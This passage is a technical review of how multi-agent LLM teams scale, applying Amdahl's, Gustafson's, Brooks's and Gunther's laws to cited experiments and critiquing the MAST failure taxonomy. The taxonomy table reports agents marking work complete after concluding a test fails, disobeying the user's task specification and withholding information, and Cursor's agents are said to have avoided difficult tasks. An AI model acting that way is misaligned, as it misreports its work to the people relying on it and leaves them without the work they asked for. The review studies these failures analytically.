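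The law also takes p as given, but in practice p depends on how somebody organises the work. Carlini's new test, for example, let sixteen agents fix different kernel bugs. Scheduling matters too. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a coding system that groups related files, gives each group to one agent, and releases each file as soon as the files it needs are ready. Agents therefore spend less time idle than if they went through the same dependency graph layer by layer, waiting for the slowest file in each layer.

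Even after a run, p is hard to work out. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, add an efficiency E, between 0 and 1, for the time that agents lose in coordinating:

S(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/(NE)).

In Lin and colleagues' example of a code review, p and E are both 0.8. The formula gives a speedup of 2.22 for four agents and 3.81 for sixteen, compared with 2.5 and 4 without losses (E = 1). They call the formula a heuristic, and it can't be exactly right, because when E is below 1 it gives a single agent a speedup of less than 1. With a constant E, the speedup also keeps rising toward 1/(1 − p) as agents are added, so the formula can't describe a team that slows down as it grows.

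The formula is mainly useful for showing that a single speedup measurement cannot determine both p and E. A speedup of 2.22 with four agents could mean that the agents coordinate imperfectly (p = 0.8, E = 0.8) or that they coordinate perfectly on a task with more serial work (p = 0.73, E = 1). To tell these apart, researchers have to measure p separately, or fix it in advance as Mieczkowski and colleagues did.

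Some published measures of parallelism do not measure speedup. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator with up to five workers on 233 desktop tasks, such as comparing prices across shops. They divided the workers' total steps by the steps on the critical path and got 2.19 for tasks with independent parts and 1.09 for serial ones. The contrast fits Amdahl's law, but the ratio compares the team only with itself, and a worker that takes needless steps can raise it. The team needed 38.7 steps on its critical path, while the workers' model needed 36.7 when it ran alone, so the team was no faster in steps. The team completed 46.4% of the tasks and the lone agent 27.9%, partly because the lone agent often stopped early with a wrong answer. The team's orchestrator also ran on a different model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may not come from teamwork alone.

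### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely run the same problem on a larger computer; they run a more detailed simulation and wait about as long as before. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics problems with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

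Gustafson fixed the running time instead of the amount of work. Let s be the serial share of the time that the parallel run takes. If that run lasts one unit of time, a single processor would need s for the serial part and N(1 − s) for everything the N processors did at once. The speedup is therefore

S = s + N(1 − s) = N − s(N − 1).

Suppose five agents have an hour to write as large a maths library as they can. One agent must spend the first six minutes settling conventions alone, and then all five write functions in parallel for the remaining 54 minutes. A single agent would need 6 + 5 × 54 = 276 minutes to write the same library, so the speedup is 4.6. With the same 10% serial share (six minutes of the hour), Amdahl's formula gives 3.57.

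The two results are consistent because the 10% is a share of a different run in each. The single agent would spend 6 of its 276 minutes, or 2.2%, on conventions, and with that serial share Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. Gustafson argues that the serial share falls as the job grows, provided the serial part stays the same size.

*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) compares a single agent with a team in a code-repair experiment. Each program had 4 to 32 modules with five bugs in each. The team assigned one agent to each faulty module, so the team and the job grew together. Each module had a written contract stating what it had to do, and the agents' repairs never conflicted. Both the single agent and the team fixed every program.

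| Modules | Single agent (minutes) | Team (minutes) | Speedup | Speedup if each check takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.05 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 3.69 | 1.32 |

Li and colleagues measured how long each agent took and then calculated how long the run would last if all agents started together, so the times are partly modelled. When the work grew eightfold, the team's calculated time hardly changed, as Gustafson's argument predicts. The team used about twice as many input tokens as the single agent at every size.

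Still, 3.69 is a small speedup for 32 agents. The single agent spent about half a minute per module, but the 32 agents needed four minutes to repair one module each. Much of the gap is probably because every agent had to read its instructions and the code afresh, and the team wasn't done until its slowest agent finished. The last column shows the effect of slow checks. Nobody can merge the repairs until the checks finish, so adding agents does not shorten that wait.

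Gustafson's argument applies to agents when the serial work grows more slowly than the rest of the job. In the contract review, the manager writes one template however many contracts there are, so this serial step doesn't grow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the decisions that need human judgement as the serial part, and interprets Gustafson's law as a reason to give agents more routine problems in the same time. But if the extra work brings a proportional increase in new decisions, the serial share stays the same, and so does Amdahl's ceiling. A maths library twice as large could have twice as many independent functions, or a chain of dependent functions twice as long.

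### Searching for one good answer

Some teams don't divide the work at all. Ten agents might each try to prove the same theorem, and the team finishes when the first one succeeds. Amdahl's law doesn't apply directly, because it assumes a fixed amount of work, and here the time each agent takes to find a proof depends on luck.

If one attempt succeeds within a day with probability q, the probability that at least one of W independent attempts succeeds is

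1 − (1 − q)^W.

*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes a program that runs 100 search processes at once. It gives the example q = 0.2 and W = 10, for which the result is 0.89. The formula predicted the program's results well on easy puzzles but badly on hard ones, where the searches arrived at the same partial designs and got stuck on the same faults. Copies of a language model could easily do the same, since they share weights and may favour the same wrong approach.

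Parallel attempts can also speed up steps that have to happen in order. In a simple model from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), a solution needs several discoveries in sequence, and an agent's chance of making the next one in any given minute doesn't depend on how long it has already looked. If there are two discoveries and each takes an hour on average, a single agent needs an average of 120 minutes to make both. With five agents that never communicate, the first to make both takes 42 minutes on average. If the agents share the first discovery as soon as one of them makes it, the average falls to 24 minutes. That is five times faster than a single agent, even though a dependency graph would show the two steps as a chain. The paper doesn't present the model as a description of real completion times. Sharing also requires a quick way to verify a discovery, since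 otherwise the other four agents may build on a mistake.

Extra attempts use extra tokens, so a stricter test is to split a fixed budget among them. *Failing to Explore* (2026) assumes that an attempt with a share x of the budget succeeds with probability cx^α, where α is below 1, so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Under this assumption, splitting helps when success is rare. For example, if α = 0.5, an attempt with a quarter of the budget is half as likely to succeed as one with the full budget. If the full budget would succeed 20% of the time, each of four short attempts succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one succeeds 34% of the time. If the full budget would always succeed, splitting it four ways lowers the chance of success to 94%.

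That conclusion depends on the assumption about α. If a proof needs an hour of connected reasoning, four attempts of fifteen minutes will all fail. The serial work sets a minimum length for any successful attempt, and adding agents cannot reduce it.

### Faster agents

A faster agent shortens both the serial and the parallel work. If every step takes 1/v of the time, the team's time becomes T(N)/v, and its speedup over the original single agent is v × S(N). At p = 0.2, one agent that works twice as fast achieves a speedup of 2, while adding more of the original agents cannot push the speedup past 1.25. At p = 0.9, five original agents achieve 3.57 and are quicker than one fast agent. Under Amdahl's assumptions, doubling an agent's speed beats adding any number of copies whenever at least half of the work is serial. Amdahl similarly concluded in 1967 that effort spent on parallel processing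 is wasted unless sequential processing improves by almost as much.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many important problems are serial by nature. It compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that needs the same total computation. Extra processors can fill in the easy puzzles' blanks at the same time, but in the hard puzzle each blank depends on others. The paper formally defines a problem as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the input, and as inherently serial otherwise. Its proposed examples of serial problems include simulating colliding bodies and answering mathematical questions.

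The definition concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so many everyday cases may still be easy to divide, and an approximate answer may need fewer steps. For cases that need a long chain of steps, Liu and colleagues recommend faster sequential hardware. A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so hardware that produces tokens faster speeds up this work.

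A faster model doesn't speed up everything an agent does. Yu and colleagues cite measurements in which running the model took 75% to 94% of the time that desktop agents spent on a task. The rest went to things like waiting for programs to respond. Amdahl's formula applies here too, with p as the model's share of the time and N as the factor by which the model speeds up. Doubling the model's speed makes the agent 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, and even an instantaneous model would make it only 4 to 17 times as fast. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a compiler would gain much less.

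## Brooks's law and the cost of communication

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, argued that extra people can slow a team down, which never happens under Amdahl's law. He wrote: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called this an "outrageous oversimplification", but the mechanisms behind it also operate in teams of agents.

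### Why a late project gets later

Managers planned software in man-months, a unit that treats twelve people working for a month as equal to one person working for a year. Brooks objected that although cost grows with the number of people times the number of months, progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only if the workers can divide the task and don't need to communicate.

Some tasks are hard to divide, as in Amdahl's law. Newcomers also have to learn the project, and whoever teaches them has to stop their own work. Finally, team members have to keep each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people make 3 pairs, five make 10 and ten make 45. According to Anderson's (2000) lecture notes on the book, training effort grows at worst in proportion to the number of people, while communication effort can grow with the number of pairs.

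Suppose three people have 60 hours of work left, so they will finish in 20 hours. Their manager adds two people, and each newcomer spends ten hours learning the project from a different member of the original team. During those ten hours only one person makes progress, which leaves 50 hours of work. Five people then need another ten hours, so the project still takes 20. But the team now has ten pairs of people instead of three, and any time the new pairs spend talking delays the project. If the manager had added two people with 300 hours of work left, the project would have taken 68 hours instead of 100, before counting the extra communication.

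Most experiments on agents start with a larger team instead of adding agents halfway, so they test the effect of team size, not of adding agents late. Much of the evidence on human programmers is also about team size. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated a large study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with four different tools, and found each time that productivity was lower in larger teams. However, Zarov and colleagues cite one study in which the activity of open-source projects grew faster than the number of developers, and a larger one that found the opposite. Lower productivity per person also doesn't necessarily mean a slower project, since ten people who each do 60% as much as a lone developer still do six times as much in total.

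### A model with a best team size

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work that a team can divide evenly, and each pair of agents must spend an hour agreeing on how their parts fit together. If everyone else stops while a pair talks, the project takes

T(n) = 100/n + n(n − 1)/2 hours.

The first term falls as the team grows and the second rises. The total is lowest with five agents, at 30 hours. With fifteen agents it is almost 112 hours, longer than one agent would need.

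The assumption that everyone else stops while two agents talk is pessimistic, because different pairs can talk at the same time. Each agent then loses only the n − 1 hours of its own conversations, and the project takes 100/n + (n − 1) hours.

| Agents | Hours if one pair talks at a time | Hours if pairs talk at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 5 | 30 | 24 |
| 8 | 40.5 | 19.5 |
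| 10 | 55 | 19 |
| 20 | 195 | 24 |

The number of conversations grows quadratically in both cases, but the delay grows only linearly in the second. The best team in that case is twice as large, though adding agents still slows it down past some point.

The performance analyst Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law combines this effect with Amdahl's. For N processors, or agents, the speedup is

C(N) = N/(1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)).

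Here α is the cost of contention, when agents queue for something only one of them can use at a time, and β is the cost of keeping their copies of shared information consistent. With β = 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a serial share of α. If β is positive, the speedup peaks at

N = √((1 − α)/β)

and then falls. The last column of the table is Gunther's law with α = 0 and β = 0.01, which gives a peak at ten agents. If ten of the 100 hours were serial (α = 0.1), nine or ten agents would need 28 hours and twenty would need 33.5. Because of the square root, doubling the best team size requires cutting β to a quarter.

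Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing Gunther's law on agents to future work. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar peak, but in accuracy, which the law does not cover. On abstract algebra questions, teams of an older open model scored 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The paper attributes the decline to coordination overhead, because the peak remained when the context length was constant. However, all three scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test may have had only 51 questions, in which case the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four questions.

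### When agents choose their own work

Mieczkowski and colleagues observed real slowdowns in their second experiment, in which the agents had to divide the twenty functions among themselves. Each round, every agent saw a list of the functions with their owners and status. It could then claim a function, edit a file, run the tests or mark a function as complete, and it could also message its teammates.

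The median speedup was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. In the first experiment, where software assigned the work, the median had been 1.36. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file in the same round, replaced files that a teammate had written, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three copies of Gemini 3 Flash all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

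The teams that divided their own work also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent wrote messages but completed nothing. One copy of Claude reported for thirteen rounds in a row that it was still blocked on the same function. Larger teams used more tokens but were not significantly faster.

The one advantage of free choice was that agents finishing early could take over work a slower teammate had not started. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds.

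The figure of 0.88 probably understates the problem, because Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that hit the round limit and repeated them up to twice. All 91 repeats were for teams that chose their own work, so the medians leave out some of those teams' worst attempts.

The functions, their dependencies and the models were the same in both experiments, so the structure of the task can't explain why the second set of teams did worse. They lost time and quality because they had to agree on who would do what. The comparison favors assigned work, though, because the software that assigned the functions already had every dependency and took almost no time, whereas an orchestrator would have to read the task and work out how to divide it.

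### Locks, planners and workers at Cursor

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a 2026 account from the coding-tool company Cursor, Wilson Lin describes similar trouble in larger teams. Cursor first gave its agents equal status and had them coordinate through one shared file, where each agent claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, did not release it or failed while holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

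In Gunther's formula, with β = 0, a speedup of two or three from twenty agents gives an α between 0.30 and 0.47, so the queue for the file slowed the agents as much as if a third to a half of the work had been serial. Carlini's sixteen agents apparently had no such queue, probably because each task had its own file, so a claim blocked only the agents that wanted the same task.

Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

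The next design separated planners from workers. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Cursor used this system to write more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could change the same code at once with few conflicts.

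Lin gives no controlled comparison and says that prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them. The account is therefore better evidence of how a team of equals can fail than of how much the hierarchy helped.

Rejecting outdated changes may also work better for code than it did for Cursor's task list. Many coding systems give each agent its own copy of the project and merge the copies at the end, when there can be many conflicts. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that detects a conflict as soon as an agent tries to write, while the agent still has the relevant reasoning in its context. On a benchmark of software libraries, scores rose steadily as the maximum number of agents went from two to eight. The cost rose in proportion, but the running time hardly changed.

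### Copies as newcomers

Like Brooks's newcomer, a copy that joins a team starts without the information its teammates have already gathered. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the effort of gathering it again the re-exploration cost. It distinguishes this from the alignment cost, the effort of reconciling parts that don't match. A single agent avoids both because its earlier decisions are already in its context.

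For a group of subtasks that could run at the same time, let τ(i) be the cost of subtask i. Running them in parallel saves time only if

sum of all τ(i) > largest τ(i) + re-exploration cost + alignment cost.

Suppose five agents each write four functions of the maths library, and each set of four takes 2,400 tokens. One agent would write all 12,000 tokens in sequence. If each of the five also uses 1,500 tokens to rediscover the conventions, and reconciling the results takes 3,000, the parallel route takes as long as writing 6,900 tokens in sequence. If reconciling takes 9,000, the parallel route takes as long as writing 12,900, and the single agent finishes first. Because all five agents rediscover the conventions simultaneously, this work adds only 1,500 tokens to the time, but it adds 7,500 to the bill.

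Lin, Ye and colleagues use tokens as a proxy for time because models are poor at predicting how long their own work will take and tend to give the time a human would need. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. Token counts leave out time spent waiting for tools.

SquidAgent reduces both kinds of overhead. Each worker starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole session, which no human newcomer can do, and the orchestrator writes down shared conventions before the workers begin. On four writing and analysis tasks, the system delivered 42.9 words per second, compared with 30.9 without the inherited session and 32.6 without the written conventions.

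Dividing the work whenever the dependency graph allowed was even slower, at 29.1 words per second. For a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices, SquidAgent wrote the chapters in parallel but the appendices in sequence, because they had to cite the exact theorem numbers and notation of every chapter. When Lin, Ye and colleagues changed the settings so that workers wrote the appendices in parallel, throughput fell from 45 to 51 words per second to between 34 and 41. No appendix depended on another's text, but all of them had to follow the same conventions.

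Measuring words per second favours long answers, but the comparison with a single agent seems fair here because SquidAgent and ordinary Claude Code delivered about the same amount of text, at similar quality, over all nine tasks. SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average and Claude Code took 1,232. The paper's timings give less support to its broader claim that parallel systems often run slower than one agent. Two of the parallel systems it tested, Flow and MacNet, were faster than Claude Code, at 897 and 313 seconds, though they also delivered much less text and scored lower on quality.

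### Tokens per agent in web development

To find the best team size, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop eight web applications, including an online shop and a library management system. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu et al. call this team size the empirical optimum.

The average number of tokens per agent is an odd thing to optimise, because whoever runs the team pays for the total, which kept rising as the team grew. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 160,000 in total, the average would fall from 100,000 to 20,000 while the bill rose by 60%. The curve also doesn't measure the team's speed or the quality of the application.

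If the average rises after eight agents, the total must be growing faster than the number of agents. We would expect this if each agent had to read more as its teammates wrote more. Wu and colleagues could not separate the tokens agents spent on communication from those they spent on the work itself, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Whether quadratic growth is unavoidable

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could communicate, but it can leave most of these links unused. If one agent is the orchestrator and the others communicate only with it, the team uses n − 1 links. Any other tree also uses n − 1, such as one in which an orchestrator directs several leads and each lead directs its own workers.

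Zarov and colleagues compare the two structures by assuming that each link takes up a fraction c of the time of the agents at both ends. In a full mesh, where everyone communicates with everyone, each agent has n − 1 links and spends

c(n − 1)

of its time on them. In a tree, the n − 1 links each occupy two agents, so the average over n agents is

2c(n − 1)/n.

With c = 5%, nine agents spend 40% of their time on communication in a mesh and an average of 8.9% in a tree. Twenty-one agents in a mesh have no time left for work. The average in a tree never exceeds 10%, however many agents there are.

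They then measured how much time their own teams spent on coordination. In Avalon-M1, an orchestrator can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of one jointly trained model. Over 21 kinds of long task, mostly software projects, coordination took up 12.0% of the teams' working time when the orchestrator could hire only one specialist, 26.7% when it could hire up to four and 30.4% when it could hire up to eight.

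The tree formula fits these measurements well (R² = 0.88). The mesh formula fits worse than a constant would (R² = −0.43). With the best-fitting c, it predicts that coordination takes 4.8% of the time with two agents and 38% with nine, but the measured shares were 12.2% and 29.1%.

The comparison depends on counting the use of shared documents as coordination. Excluding it lowers the average share per agent from 21.3% to 12.5%, worsens the fit of the tree and improves that of the mesh. The orchestrator also chose how many specialists to hire, and may have hired more for harder tasks, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of adding an agent.

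The agents also did not communicate through a tree. Specialists spent only 1% to 3% of their time coordinating with the orchestrator, and they coordinated more with each other as teams grew. In software teams, each specialist gained about one contact for every three teammates added, compared with three in a mesh. If that rate held in larger teams, the total number of contacts would still grow quadratically, but more slowly than in a mesh. When the number of specialists doubled, they read each other's work records about 3.7 times as often. Teams of nine are too small to show whether the share of time spent on coordination would level off, as it does in a tree.

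Another way to limit the growth is to cap what each agent reads. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, a search of the shared store returns at most k messages, ranked by relevance and by how often other messages cite them, so the length of each read stays bounded however many agents are writing. This suits work in which an agent can make progress with only some of the findings. It would be riskier on the maths library, where an agent that didn't see the message about missing values could write a function that doesn't fit the others.

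### What communication is worth

Cutting communication as far as possible is not the best policy either. Zarov and colleagues extend Amdahl's law to include what a team gains from communicating. If a single agent needs one unit of time, the team needs

(1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d,

where φ is the share of time that agents spend on the task itself, ρ is the share of their parallel work that is useful, and d is any delay from coordination that doesn't overlap with work. Messages lower φ but can raise ρ, by preventing two agents from doing the same thing or by catching a mistake.

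For nine agents with p = 0.9, Amdahl's law alone gives a speedup of 5. With d = 0.1, the speedup is 2.6 if the agents spend 30% of their time coordinating (φ = 0.7) and 80% of their work is useful. It is 2.4 if they spend only 5% of their time coordinating (φ = 0.95) but half of their work is useless. If d is as large as p, no team of agents can be faster than a single agent.

Zarov and colleagues' training data fit this pattern, although the differences were small. Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it. Small teams did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and large teams when they spent 15% to 20%.

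The content of the messages probably matters more than their number. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave a strong lead agent between 2 and 16 workers running on a weaker model. Workers that helped with planning improved on the lead alone at every team size, by 3.2% with two workers and 7.1% with sixteen. Extra workers for writing or checking code added little. The paper attributes this difference to the planners returning new information about the program the team had to reproduce, while the others only subdivided work that the lead could already coordinate. Teams that sent more messages did not score higher.

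### The price of a hierarchy

The tree formula gives an average, which understates the load on a central agent. If every worker reports to one orchestrator, the orchestrator has n − 1 links and spends c(n − 1) of its time on them, as much as any agent in a full mesh. With c = 5%, communication takes up all of the orchestrator's time once the team reaches twenty-one agents.

Extra layers solve this problem but lengthen the route between workers. An orchestrator with ten leads, each with ten workers, makes a team of 111 agents. It has 110 links instead of the 6,105 pairs in a mesh, and no agent has more than eleven. But a message between workers under different leads has to pass through both leads and the orchestrator, and each of them can delay it or leave something out. In Avalon-M1, leads took in about five times as much text from their teammates as they passed up to the orchestrator. This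 saved the orchestrator a lot of reading but made it rely on each lead to judge what mattered.

Cursor added an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed and the worker agents could already handle conflicts themselves. A person who directs several coding sessions at once can also become a bottleneck. McKinney, a software developer writing about Brooks and coding agents, notes that different sessions may produce contradictory plans, which a person then has to reconcile.

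Wu and colleagues measured the delay in a team where specialists worked through a central coordinator. The team took an average of 214.5 seconds on five web applications, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens and had a slightly higher completion rate (85.7% against 82.0%). Most of the extra time came from one inventory application, which took the team more than twice as long as Claude Code. The team was about 6% slower on the other four, so the usual delay may be much smaller than the average.

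Agents can reduce the load on whoever is in the middle of a hierarchy in a way that people can't, because they can read a colleague's complete work record without interrupting. In Avalon-M1's software teams, specialists read the lead's record fifteen times as often as they read another specialist's. The lead wrote much of the code itself and spent only 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. This resembles the "surgical team" that Brooks recommended, in which one person does the central work and the others support it. Communication still takes work, but most of it falls on the agents doing the reading, who can read at the same time.

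## Failure taxonomies built from recorded runs

Some researchers have read the records of whole runs and classified the mistakes they found, because speedups and token counts measure how much a team loses but don't identify the causes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the list that later studies most often start from.

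### Building MAST

A trace records every message, tool call and result in a run. Cemri and colleagues first collected about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five open-source systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, a team of agents built on AppWorld operates simulated phone apps, and AG2 solved mathematics problems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on the traces, using a method from sociology called open coding. Readers start without categories, label what they notice, and keep comparing and merging the labels until further traces add nothing new.

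The next step was to check that different people would apply the list in the same way. Three annotators labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the exercise on new traces. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two annotators each mark a failure in 10% of traces. By chance alone they would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a κ of only 0.44.

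κ was 0.24 in the first round, 0.92 in the second and 0.84 in the third. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two. By then the annotators had spent about ten hours settling disagreements with each other, so a newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less. On traces from two systems that had played no part in writing the definitions, κ was 0.79.

Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 label 1,642 traces from seven systems, the original five plus Magentic-One and OpenManus. In a test against human labels, o1 was right 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. But the published error rates imply that the human annotators marked only about 16% of the possible failures, so a judge that never marked any would still have been right 84% of the time. o1 missed 23% of the failures that people had marked. According to an earlier version of the paper, this test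 used the third round of human labels, which covered five traces, so the test's figures are all rough.

### The fourteen modes

MAST has fourteen failure modes in three categories. The frequencies below come from the final version of October 2025.

| Category | Mode | Share of labels | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | 15.7% | A planner wrote the same plan for a plotting bug twice |
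| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | One agent found that a problem lacked necessary information; the other kept asking it to continue |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | ChatDev gave a word game a fixed word list after the user had ruled that out |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% | An agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation |
| | Disobeying a role | 1.5% | A junior role ends a discussion that its superior should end |
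| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | An agent concludes that a test fails, then marks the work complete |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | Agents worked out how much a man had spent, then answered how much he had left |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent that needed an access token used a password instead |
| | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue starts again for no reason |
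| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards a colleague's correction |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | An agent knew that the username was a phone number but didn't tell the agent logging in |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Tests of a chess program missed the movement rules for most pieces |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Agents averaged nine quiz scores as if there were ten, and nobody checked |
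| | Premature termination | 6.2% | The team stops before it has finished |

The percentages are shares of all the labels. One run can have several labels, so the percentages don't show how many runs had each problem. In 400 of the runs, which used open-weight models, o1 assigned 1,887 labels. Step repetition accounted for 17% of those labels but occurred in 82% of those 400 runs.

Misalignment accounts for 32.3% of failures, but two fifths of these are cases of agents acting against their own reasoning, which an agent can do alone. The figure therefore should not be read as the share of failures that come from poor agreement. Withholding information, perhaps the most obvious team failure, is the rarest failure mode of all.

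### Better designs and better models

Cemri and colleagues found that the seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are out of date, because the systems ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates also come from several benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. At the time, ChatDev completed only a third of a set of simple programs such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku.

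Cemri and colleagues changed the design of ChatDev's team but kept its model. On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate was originally 25.0%. It rose to 34.4% with new instructions that let only senior roles end a discussion and told reviewers to look for edge cases. It reached 40.6% with a new structure in which the team kept revising until its chief technology officer agent accepted every review.

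The new structure raised the number of tasks solved from 8 to 13 out of 32. Even if it lost none of the tasks the old one had solved, a sign test on five improvements gives p = 0.06. The new structure also allowed more model calls, and no single agent was tested with the same allowance. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programs, the score rose from 89.6% to 91.5%. For AG2 with GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 85% to 90%, while splitting the work among three specialised roles made no significant difference (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, the prompt and the new roles each raised accuracy to about 89%.

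Cemri and colleagues conclude that better base models will not be enough to make teams reliable. They argue that success improved when the design changed and the model stayed the same, and that organisations of intelligent people can also fail because they are badly organised. The experiments support the claim that design matters, but testing the conjecture about better models would require keeping the design fixed and improving the model.

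Their data include one such comparison. ChatDev and MetaGPT each attempted 100 programming tasks with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and again with the stronger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Runs averaged 6.9 failure labels with CodeLlama and 2.5 with Qwen2.5-Coder. In ChatDev, the stronger model reduced task derailment from 76 runs to 9, but repeated steps fell only from 97 runs to 96, and failures to recognise when to stop fell only from 97 to 94. MetaGPT, using the stronger model on the same tasks, repeated steps in 35 runs and failed to recognise when to stop in 3. The stronger model therefore removed some failures, and MetaGPT's different design avoided others that remained almost as common in ChatDev after the change of model. This supports the conjecture, though only for two models that are weak by current standards.

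### What the counts can prove

The gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT also means that MAST's frequencies depend on which systems were sampled, so they are not failure rates for multi-agent teams in general. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supplied 83% of the 1,642 traces. In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 traces, failing to ask for clarification made up 11.65% of the labels, compared with 6.8% in the later version. Ignoring another agent's input made up 0.17%, compared with 1.9% later.

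Other systems fail in ways the fourteen modes don't name. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one codebase, reports that 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a mathematics benchmark occurred because its model did not reply in the required format. In a forecasting experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, two of three case studies clearly matched MAST categories. The third, in which agents trying to reach consensus drifted towards a middle value, fitted no single mode.

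A label names a symptom, which can have several causes. An agent may act without a fact because another agent withheld it, because the agent received it but ignored it, or because the software cut it from the agent's context. The symptom also may not have affected the result. In 30 ChatDev runs with known outcomes, step repetition occurred in 20% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. Successful runs averaged 1.0 labels and failed runs 1.35. Cemri and colleagues describe failing to stop and withholding information as more fatal because these modes appeared only in failed runs, but across ChatDev and MetaGPT together, the first appeared in only four runs and the second in two.

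MAST also lacks a single-agent control. Only three of its modes clearly require a second agent (disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring a colleague), and together they make up about 4% of the labels. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes failures that happen without a team. Agents forget the original goal on long tasks, repeat tool calls that have already failed, and invent missing values instead of asking for them. Some of MAST's own teams were close to single agents. In the published AG2 examples, the second agent does little except run code and send the same request to continue, and AG2 accounts for 36% of the traces. To learn how much a team adds to these failures, researchers would have to label single-agent runs on the same tasks.

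MAST's most serious gap for studying task structure is inefficiency, which Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out. In one run, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one at a time, although a single request could have fetched them all. MAST has no failure mode for that, or for dividing a job that one agent should have kept. If the three agents that shared the three-step diorite wall task had followed their instructions, told each other everything and checked the result, their run would have contained no failure under MAST. The taxonomy can therefore document failures of agreement and checking, but its lack of labels for badly divided tasks is not evidence that such tasks are rare.

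### Two taxonomies from October 2026

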